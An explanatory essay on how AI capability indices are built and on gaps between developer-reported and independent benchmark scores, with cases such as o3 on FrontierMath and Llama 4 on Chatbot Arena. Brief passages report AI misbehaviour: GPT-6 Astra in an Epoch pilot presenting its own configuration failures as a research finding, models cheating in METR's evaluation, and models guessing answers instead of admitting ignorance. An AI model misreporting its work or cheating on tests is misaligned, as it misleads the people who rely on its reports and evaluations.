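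The software has only the scores to work from, so it must estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues chose the values that made the squared differences between expected and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values. The scores can't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 and measures everything else relative to them.

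The current version uses Bayesian statistics, which yield a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI publishes the mean of that range and a 90% interval. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so that noisier benchmarks affect the result less.

### What goes into the Epoch index

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' reports for 14 mostly older ones, such as MMLU and HellaSwag. It rescales scores so that random guessing earns zero, and adjusts the maximum for any known share of faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the questions in its three easier tiers, so a raw score of 40% on those tiers becomes 40/57,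 or 70%.

When a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different reasoning efforts or providers, Epoch AI takes the highest. This suits an index of what models can do at their best. But some of the variation between runs is chance, so a model tested in many settings has more opportunities for a lucky result.

The outside scores also come from different scaffolds, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The statistical model treats these differences as noise, which works if they are unrelated to the language model being tested, but not if one company's models regularly get better scaffolds than another's. The interval around a model's ECI score does not account for such a consistent advantage.

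Missing results cause a similar problem, because developers may publish results only for the benchmarks on which their models do well. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that relying on developers' reports alone could bias its index, but says that its own runs and the independent leaderboards reduce the bias because they report both good and bad results. The index includes a model only if at least four of the model's rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%, since a score near either end gives little information about the model's capability.

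### Reading small gaps on the index

In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, with an interval from 158.4 to 170.3, and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.2. Both scores depend on the same estimates of benchmark difficulty, so the two models probably share much of this uncertainty. Overlapping intervals therefore don't prove that the order of two models is uncertain. The 0.3-point gap is still tiny, however. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, and at that rate 0.3 points is about eight days of progress.

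Scores can also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave a score of 166 for Fable 5.1, a 2-point difference as large as the lead Lee reported. Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so new results for other models can shift a model's score even if its own results stay the same. Fable 5.1 may also have received new results.

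Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That depends on the assumed formula, and another curve that fitted the scores about as well could stretch one part of the scale. The time horizon is a more concrete guide. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people need for the task. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

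### A fixed set with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, takes a different approach to its Intelligence Index. It runs a chosen set of benchmarks on each model and computes a weighted average:

index = Σ weight × score, where the weights add up to 1

Choosing the weights is a judgement about what matters. In the invented table, A leads B by one point on the unweighted average, but if the third benchmark gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, B leads 75.0 to 74.5.

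Because one organisation runs every test, no results are missing and the conditions can be the same for every model. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of office work in business software, to its own agent scaffold to test all models consistently and keep adding new models. As with ARC-AGI-3, a common scaffold may still suit some models better than others.

Testing every model on every benchmark is expensive, which limits how many benchmarks the index can include. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in November with a score of 65 over nine evaluation suites. The model generated 275 million tokens, almost four times the median, which comes to about $11,000 at the listed price of $40 per million output tokens.

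ECI can include far more benchmarks because most of the results already exist. Nobody sets its weights by hand, but the choice of benchmarks has much the same effect. At least eight of its 59 benchmarks test mathematics, counting both versions of FrontierMath, and a different selection would give a different idea of general capability. The weights in Artificial Analysis's index are easier to challenge because a reader can recalculate the average from the separate scores, while recalculating ECI requires refitting the whole statistical model.

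### How far benchmarks agree

An index that gives each model one number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues tested this by using each model's single capability estimate to reproduce its scores on individual benchmarks. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, meaning that the estimate accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40.

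These figures are high partly because the models differ so much. The data run from early models to GPT-5, and a newer model usually beats a much older one at nearly everything. Agreement is likely to be weaker among the leading models of a given month, which are the ones people most want to rank.

A combined score can still be more useful than any of its parts. Ho and colleagues used their capability estimates to predict the time horizons that the research organisation METR had measured, and got an R² of 0.85. They could do the same with 18 of the individual benchmarks, which gave a median R² of 0.62. A few of these exceeded 0.85, but each of those results was based on at most 13 models, too few to mean much. SWE-bench Verified gave a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than using the average time horizon for every model.

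The errors also differed by developer. Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified and worse than expected on GeoBench, which requires working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A single score averages out these differences. Ho and colleagues take them as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google on images.

### Cutting a suite, and the price of diversity

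If benchmarks largely agree, an evaluator should be able to drop many of them and keep nearly the same ranking. How many depends on how close the models are and how much the gap between them varies from benchmark to benchmark. Suppose A is better than B by an average of d points over all the benchmarks one might use, and the gap has a standard deviation of s points across them. With k benchmarks drawn at random, the chance of getting the right order is approximately

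Φ(d√k / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The table assumes that A is 2 points better.

| Variation in the gap (s) | 4 benchmarks | 16 benchmarks | 64 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 points | 69% | 84% | 98% |

Combining benchmarks into one ranking involves a trade-off between diversity and stability. A suite with more varied tasks covers more, but its ranking of models depends more on which tasks are included. Four similar benchmarks rank the models as reliably as 64 diverse ones, but they cover little.

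The formula applies to a random selection, and a deliberate one may do better. Ye and colleagues found that the best small subsets of BIG-bench contained few similar tasks. This fits the trade-off, because they were trying to recover the results of a diverse suite, and several versions of one task give little information about the rest. An evaluator who only wants to rank very different models roughly can use a much smaller subset than one who wants to separate the top two.

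The rank reversal with C and D has the same cause. It is possible only because A beats B on some benchmarks and B beats A on others. If A beat B on every benchmark, then on each one A would also beat every model that B beats, so adding models could not give B a higher mean win rate.

The mean win rate works like the Borda count, a voting system in which candidates earn points for each rival they beat on a ballot, with benchmarks as the voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more candidates, no rule for merging rankings can always meet three conditions: it ranks A above B if every voter does, it orders A and B only by how voters rank those two, and it doesn't simply copy one voter. The mean win rate fails the second condition. The theorem doesn't apply to a plain average, which uses the scores rather than just their order, but averaging treats a point on one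 benchmark as equal to a point on another.

### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone using the general index to choose between them for programming would have picked GPT-6 Astra, the weaker of the two in that field.

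A small gap in ECI scores can also correspond to a large difference on a hard task. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Their ECI scores in mid-2026 were 161.0, 158.3 and 158.6. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the ECI formula would turn Fable's 2.7-point lead over Opus into a rise from 8.3% to about 14%, so a single underlying ability could account for much of the difference between them. GPT-5.5's result is harder to explain this way, because its ECI score is slightly higher than that of Opus but it succeeds on fewer projects.

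Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to human employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the unmet requirements may be the hardest ones and a person still has to find and fix the faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

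Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested in the next round, in November, met the employee standard, including the two at the top of ECI. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on ECI. The October round had only 11 tasks. If November's had about as many, the gap could come from just two tasks on which Claude met every requirement and GPT met none. The tasks also reflect one research organisation's needs. Even so, someone choosing a model for similar work should give this result more weight than a tie on ECI.

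Other rankings from the same month order the two models differently. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, biology and finance, that its creators expect to be especially valuable for leading models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering.

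| Ranking, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude ahead |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly tied |
| GDPx | GPT ahead |
| Epoch AI's own work tasks | Claude ahead by 17 points |

None of these rankings include speed or price. O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, which may be acceptable for an overnight legal search but not for a live conversation.

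An average of accuracies also can't distinguish a model that admits it doesn't know from one that guesses. Artificial Analysis measures this with the AA-Omniscience test, which records how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Two models that each answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly would have the same accuracy, but one with a rate of 59% would give 236 wrong answers and one with a rate of 4% would give 16.

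## Developer-reported and independent scores

Some of the scores in these rankings, including some in Epoch AI's index, come from the companies that developed the models. A developer usually knows best how to run its model, but it also gains the most from a high score.

### How a release table is made

Developers usually release a new model with a table that compares it with its rivals. They can run the rivals themselves or copy the scores from elsewhere. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, drawn at random from 64 linked from the documentation of a Hugging Face software library. In eight reports, the developer had rerun the compared models under one set-up. In 22, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. Only eight of the 40 included any evaluation by a third party.

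Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the reports, and a third from xAI settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the quotes they gave were in the reports, but no human has checked their judgements. The first two models agreed fairly well on these questions, with a kappa of 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sample has no closed models, and it also leaves out open models without a linked paper, which Türkoğlu considers the least documented.

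The numbers in a release table can also change at the last minute. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra from 3 September 2026 with the page as it stood a day later. Some of the changes, in percent:

| Score on OpenAI's page | First copy | After republication | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 |
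| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5, under review |

The FrontierMath changes involve few questions, though they look large. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this tier has 43 problems, two of them public, leaving 41 for testing. Fable's three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers.

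OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, scaffold and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected the available models. It was considering going back to 5.5% on ExploitBench because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Not every change favoured OpenAI, as Fable 5.1's score on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, rose from 56.6% to 58.1%.

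OpenAI reported a score of 98.6% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in a draft sent to journalists, but 99.99% on the published page. ARC Prize's own adapter scores were 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched from one setting to the other. OpenAI discloses on the page that scores are the maximum at any effort. But the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, and a rival's leaderboard score may come from a single setting.

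### MMLU with one set of prompts

In 2024, Stanford CRFM reran 25 models on all of MMLU and compared the results with the developers' scores. Every model got the same five solved examples per subject and had to reply with a letter. Here are eight of the 25. A positive gap means the developer's score is higher.

| Model | Weights | Developer | HELM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | Closed | 78.5 | 73.5 | +5.0 |
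| GPT-4 | Closed | 86.4 | 82.4 | +4.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 86.8 | 84.6 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Closed | 71.8 | 70.0 | +1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 60.1 | 56.6 | +3.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open | 77.6 | 77.8 | −0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | Open | 54.8 | 55.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Open | 64.3 | 66.1 | −1.8 |

All eight closed models scored lower on MMLU in HELM than in their developers' reports, by an average of 3.1 points. The 17 open models scored 0.5 points higher on average, and all but Mistral 7B were within 1.8 points of their reported scores. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a score is about 0.3 points, and chance can't explain the larger gaps.

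The larger gaps for closed models don't show that their developers exaggerated. Anthropic's API rejected HELM's standard prompt for Claude 2, so the HELM team had to rewrite it. Claude 3 replied in full sentences until the team added an instruction to answer with a single letter. The developers' scores for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 came from private versions that outsiders couldn't query. Anyone can download an open model and test exactly what the developer tested, which probably explains much of the better agreement for open models. Five of the eight closed models are also Anthropic's, so the eight results aren't independent.

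The gaps matter most to readers comparing figures from different reports. Claude 2.1 is 0.9 points ahead of Mixtral 8x22B by the developers' numbers but 4.3 points behind in HELM. Mistral 7B's lead over Llama 2 13B shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.2 in HELM. Mistral's report is one of the eight that Türkoğlu identifies as having rerun comparisons, so a developer can evaluate all the models the same way and still use a pipeline in which its own model scores higher than it does elsewhere.

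When Google launched Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's 90.0% on MMLU with GPT-4's 86.4%, but Gemini Ultra's score came from a method that combines several chains of reasoning, while GPT-4's came from ordinary 5-shot prompts. With 5-shot prompts, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

Independent scores don't always agree with each other either. Another research group had measured 65.2% for Gemini Pro, 4.8 points below HELM's 70.0%. HELM's score was only 1.8 points below Google's own 71.8%.

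### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI later made a similar comparison on GPQA Diamond with the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. It computed

z = (developer's score − Epoch AI's score) / Epoch AI's standard error

and called a gap significant if z was above 1.96 or below −1.96. For GPT-5, z is (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2 = 0.55.

| Model | Developer | Epoch AI | Gap | Standard error | z |
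|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

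None of the gaps is significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. The data rule out large exaggerations. If any of these developers had quietly reported a majority vote over many answers, as in the Grok 3 charts, its gap would probably have been much wider.

They can't rule out a small upward bias. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a gap has to exceed 5.3 points to be statistically significant. If a developer added 3 points to its score, the gap would be significant only about one time in five.

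Pooling the models reduces the uncertainty a little. The average gap is +0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if we treat the eight errors as independent. The 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 2.5 points, which includes both no bias and a bias of 2 points, often more than the difference between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed. Without that score, six of the seven remaining gaps are positive, the average is +1.1, and the interval runs from −0.9 to 3.1.

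The standard errors are also larger than this comparison requires, because they include uncertainty from the choice of questions, and both sides used the same 198. Under the assumptions of Miller's example, variation in a model's answers produces a standard error of 2.9 points for a single run and 0.7 points for an average of 16. The 2.8-point gap for Llama 4 Maverick would therefore be significant if Meta had also averaged 16 runs, but not if it ran the benchmark once. Epoch AI's table doesn't list how many runs each developer used.

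### A competitor's rerun

Developers sometimes check rivals' published scores before they use their own measurements in a comparison. Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) did this in *dQwen3.5* for a family of diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a reply in flexible order rather than strictly from left to right. They retested four rival models and compared 18 scores with the published ones. The median difference was about 2 points. Twelve of the new scores were lower than published, five were higher, and one was the same.

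Two scores were about 13 points lower in the retest by Xue and colleagues than the developers had reported. Dream-7B fell from 57.9% to 44.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Its developers had used random sampling and a separate program to clean up the generated code, while the retest used one decoding scheme for every model. Dream-Coder-7B fell from 75.9% to 62.4% on MBPP, another programming benchmark. Its developers had used a 378-problem version without solved examples, while the retest used 500 problems with three solved examples. The retest doesn't show how much each difference in method contributed to the drops.

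A median difference of 2 points is enough to change which model wins. On the retested scores, the largest dQwen3.5 model beats its three rivals on four of seven benchmarks. If the rivals' published scores were used where they exist, it would win on only two. For example, it beats Dream-7B on school arithmetic by 75.0% to 74.9%, but Dream's published score is 77.2%. The common decoding scheme is reasonable, and Xue and colleagues publish both sets of scores. However, a competitor chose that scheme, and it replaces settings that the rivals' developers had picked for their own models.

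### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement began in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. In the demonstration, o3 solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and within days Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 15-point gap. Even if each test had used only 150 problems, the standard error of the gap would be about 4 points. The tests also differed in at least three other ways.

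The two tests used different amounts of computing power. BusinessGhana reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the launch that the company's score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". The model was also different. Dataconomy describes the public o3 as tuned for chat and product use, with smaller compute tiers than the December version. On a different benchmark, ARC Prize also got clearly lower scores from the released model than from the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that the number of problems in FrontierMath had changed between the two tests.

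OpenAI's December figures included both the 25% score and a lower one that matched Epoch AI's 10%. If both came from the same preview model and the same problems, the way OpenAI used the model was enough to raise the score from 10% to 25%. The later model and problem set would then not be needed to explain the gap, though they may still have had some effect.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the higher figure measured. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, listed extreme computing power, tools, scaffolding and majority voting as possible explanations. He was fairly sure the public had no way to get such performance from the model. The number had impressed him at first because, according to the post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, he had expected a model that scored 25% on FrontierMath to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

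OpenAI published the lower score, and Chen mentioned the unusual settings, so the evidence doesn't support accusing OpenAI of fabrication. But most people heard the 25% score and couldn't find out how much it would cost to reproduce.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but a planned holdout set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know this. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the relationship and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Prior access to the answers would be a reason to worry about contamination, but contamination would not explain the gap, since a model that had learned the answers would do well in both tests.

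### Llama 4 Maverick and the best of many variants

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and outsiders learned within days that the model ranked on Chatbot Arena was not the released one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the Rasch model but uses an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty.

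Meta had entered a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the released version to the site, and changed their rules. Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its results. Forlini recalls that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

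The experimental version was also one of many models that Meta tested on the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private Meta models in the run-up to the release, and ten from Google in the first three months of 2025. Companies could test several variants privately and publish only the score they liked. Academic laboratories tested no private variants during those months, and Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew they could do this.

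Publishing only the best of several scores raises the expected result even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. The intervals around the two scores imply a standard error of about 11 points each, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. With that error, the best score would be too high by about 6 points on average among two identical models, 17 among ten, and 22 among 27.

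They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. If a company picks the better variant and releases it, its customers benefit, and only the part of the score due to luck is misleading. The whole score is misleading if the company releases a different model instead.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is less reliable on the size of the effect. It gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and 50 points for 20 variants in another. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this.

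Selective reporting also occurs in ordinary release tables, where a developer may leave out a benchmark on which its model did badly. Rerunning the evaluations behind the published scores would not reveal the omission.

### Telling the causes apart

A gap between a developer's score and an independent one can have several causes, and each leaves different evidence.

| Cause | Evidence that would identify it | Example |
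|---|---|---|
| Different settings | The gap closes when an outsider copies the developer's settings | Gemini Ultra's 90.0% and 83.7% on MMLU |
| Different model | The gap remains with the same settings and appears on other benchmarks too | Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena |
| Different items | The gap closes on the questions that both tests share | Possibly Dream-Coder-7B on MBPP |
| Selective reporting | New runs tend to score below the published one, or records show unpublished runs | Meta's 27 private variants |
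| Error | Logs show failed requests, a wrong setting or a copying mistake | Possibly the reversed changes on OpenAI's Astra page |

When an independent score differs from the developer's, the settings are usually the best thing to check first, because they can have large effects and an outsider can often change them. LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores differed by 15 points because of the software used to test it, even though the weights and questions were the same. If the developer hasn't described its settings, the outsider has to guess them, and any remaining gap could still come from a setting nobody thought of.

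A developer's score and an independent score may differ because the two evaluations tested different versions of a model. An evaluator can rule this out for an open model by downloading the weights, provided the developer tested the version it released. This is harder to check for a closed model, because the developer can change the model offered under the same name, though it helps if the provider offers dated versions.

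When many developer-reported scores differ from independent ones, the direction of the gaps can help explain them. Honest mistakes should raise some scores and lower others, while cherry-picking results and tuning settings for the developer's own model both push published scores up. The one-sided gaps for closed models in HELM are therefore not enough alone to distinguish tuning from cherry-picking. That would require knowing how many runs and prompts the developer tried, which release reports seldom include.

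None of the five causes proves misconduct. A developer may have good reasons to use its own scaffold or more reasoning, and anyone can load the wrong file. The case becomes serious when a developer knows that a score doesn't describe the product and lets customers believe it does. Of the cases here, Llama 4 comes closest to this, since Meta knew which model it had entered. However, the model's name included the word "Experimental", and the dispute was over whether that was enough disclosure. The site's practice at the time allowed developers to test many private variants, so its operators share responsibility for that testing.

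### What a rerun can't detect

If two organisations test the same model with the same questions and answer key, any mistakes in those materials will affect both scores. Agreement between the scores therefore shows that the measurement is repeatable, but not that the benchmark measures ability.

Contamination is the most important problem that independent testing on the same questions does not reveal. A model that memorised GPQA Diamond during training would score equally high whether its developer or Epoch AI ran the test. Detecting the memorisation requires new questions of the same kind or access to the training data.

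The FrontierMath holdout was meant to provide such questions. OpenAI would receive the 50 problems but not their solutions, so it couldn't train a model on the official answers, though it could still have mathematicians solve the problems. A score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of 6 points, so the holdout could expose a model that had learned most of the answers, but not one that had gained only 5 points from learning some of them.

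A developer can also train for a test without having seen its questions. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, an automatic test that closely tracks Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site. A faithful rerun of ArenaHard would confirm the higher win rate but would not show how narrow the improvement was.

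Even the people who run a benchmark can miss faulty questions for a long time. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath's problems and assumed a rate of 10% as a precaution. Its June 2026 audit found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, of which it corrected 135 and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores went up and the ranking stayed broadly the same. Both well-known o3 scores come from the version before this audit, so both were probably too low, and comparing them could not have revealed this.

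### Evaluators' money and access

Independent evaluators depend in several ways on the companies they evaluate. Good benchmarks are expensive, and Epoch AI approached several funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI on FrontierMath. Epoch AI may publish results for any model on the problems OpenAI commissioned, but it can't show the questions to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI can therefore study most of the benchmark, which its competitors can't do. Epoch AI now discloses the arrangement on the benchmark's page.

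Keeping questions private protects them from contamination, but readers then have to trust whoever holds them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines this problem for leaderboards that hide part of their evaluation process, such as those of Chatbot Arena and the company Scale AI.

Evaluators who get access to a model before its release often have to accept conditions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw text of the model's reasoning, which ordinary users don't get. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published post. METR discloses these terms at the top of the post, but readers can't know what it would have written without them. METR also warns that its result depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating by the model, so even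 an evaluator with good access may not get one clear score.

Two companies gave independent evaluators more access in late 2026. One was Anthropic, whose *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should be experts and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

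OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

Evaluators have asked for this kind of access mainly for safety reasons. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, since some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using a model internally. With the same access, evaluators could also count unpublished runs, check which version of the model produced a benchmark score, or search the training data for test questions, none of which they can do through an API.

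The plans published so far concentrate on risk assessments and don't commit either company to an outside check of its release tables. More access also wouldn't improve the tests themselves. An evaluator working inside Anthropic would still have marked correct answers wrong when using FrontierMath's old answer key. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the point about access in its title, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the state of the science and the field's independence.

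## Recording the settings behind a score

LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores and OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath were published without the settings that produced them. Hugging Face had to run eight models through three programs to explain why LLaMA 65B had two different MMLU scores, and outsiders can still only guess how OpenAI got its FrontierMath score.

An evaluator who wants to rerun a test needs a record of every choice that could have changed the result. A reader comparing two scores needs to know how the tests differed and, if the gap is small, the results on each question behind both scores, because two percentages aren't enough for a paired test.

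### One complete record

The table is a full record for an invented model, "Larch 2", tested by an invented laboratory.

| Entry | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Result | 75.0% accuracy (594 of 792 answers correct) |
| Model | Larch 2, dated version larch-2-2026-09-14 |
| Access | The developer's own API, 3–4 October 2026 |
| Evaluator | Northfield Lab, which had no part in building the model |
| Questions | GPQA Diamond, all 198; dataset version 7c2e; options shuffled with seed 11 |
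| Prompt | No system message, no solved examples. "Answer the question below. Think first, then close with a line 'Answer:' and one letter." Then the question and the options, lettered A to D |
| Decoding | Temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0 (the API allows no others); high reasoning effort; limit of 64,000 tokens, including reasoning; no seed available |
| Tools and scaffold | None |
| Scoring | The letter after the last "Answer:"; any other form counts as wrong (5 replies) |
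| Averaging | Mean of four runs of the whole benchmark |
| Standard error | 2.7 points for questions of this kind; 0.9 points for these 198 questions |
| Failures | 9 failed requests, all sent again; 12 replies cut off and counted as wrong |
| Other runs | Two trials on five GPQA questions outside the Diamond set; no other full runs |
| Software | In-house harness 2.1, code version 4e1d09b, list of package versions attached |
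| Files | Every prompt, reply and score, with a checksum |

A second laboratory could repeat this test and check whether it had reproduced the result. The 0.9 points cover only the variation in the model's answers, so if the laboratory repeated the test faithfully, the two four-run averages should differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 0.9, or about 2.5 points, 95% of the time. A larger gap would suggest that something had changed, such as the way the provider runs the model.

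Release tables lack the entry for other runs more often than any other entry. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a score is typical or the best of ten runs. An outsider could check the other settings by rerunning the test, but would have to trust the laboratory about how many runs it discarded.

Most of these entries also appear in *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes. The guidance tells evaluators to keep complete logs, including those of any language model that grades the answers, and to label each run as a trial, a development run or a final test.

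### Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever, the project behind the earlier comparison of perplexity formulas, gives such records a common format and a public database. Batzner and colleagues developed the format with structured comments from about 40 researchers and looser feedback from about 110 more. Each evaluation run becomes one JSON file with four blocks of information:

- the source, including whether the model's developer or somebody else ran the test
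- the model, and the provider or local software that ran it
- the generation settings, such as temperature
- the results, with the meaning of each metric

The last block matters because a score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but poor on a programming test, where higher is better. An optional second file holds the prompt, reply and score for each question or, for an agent, the full series of tool calls.

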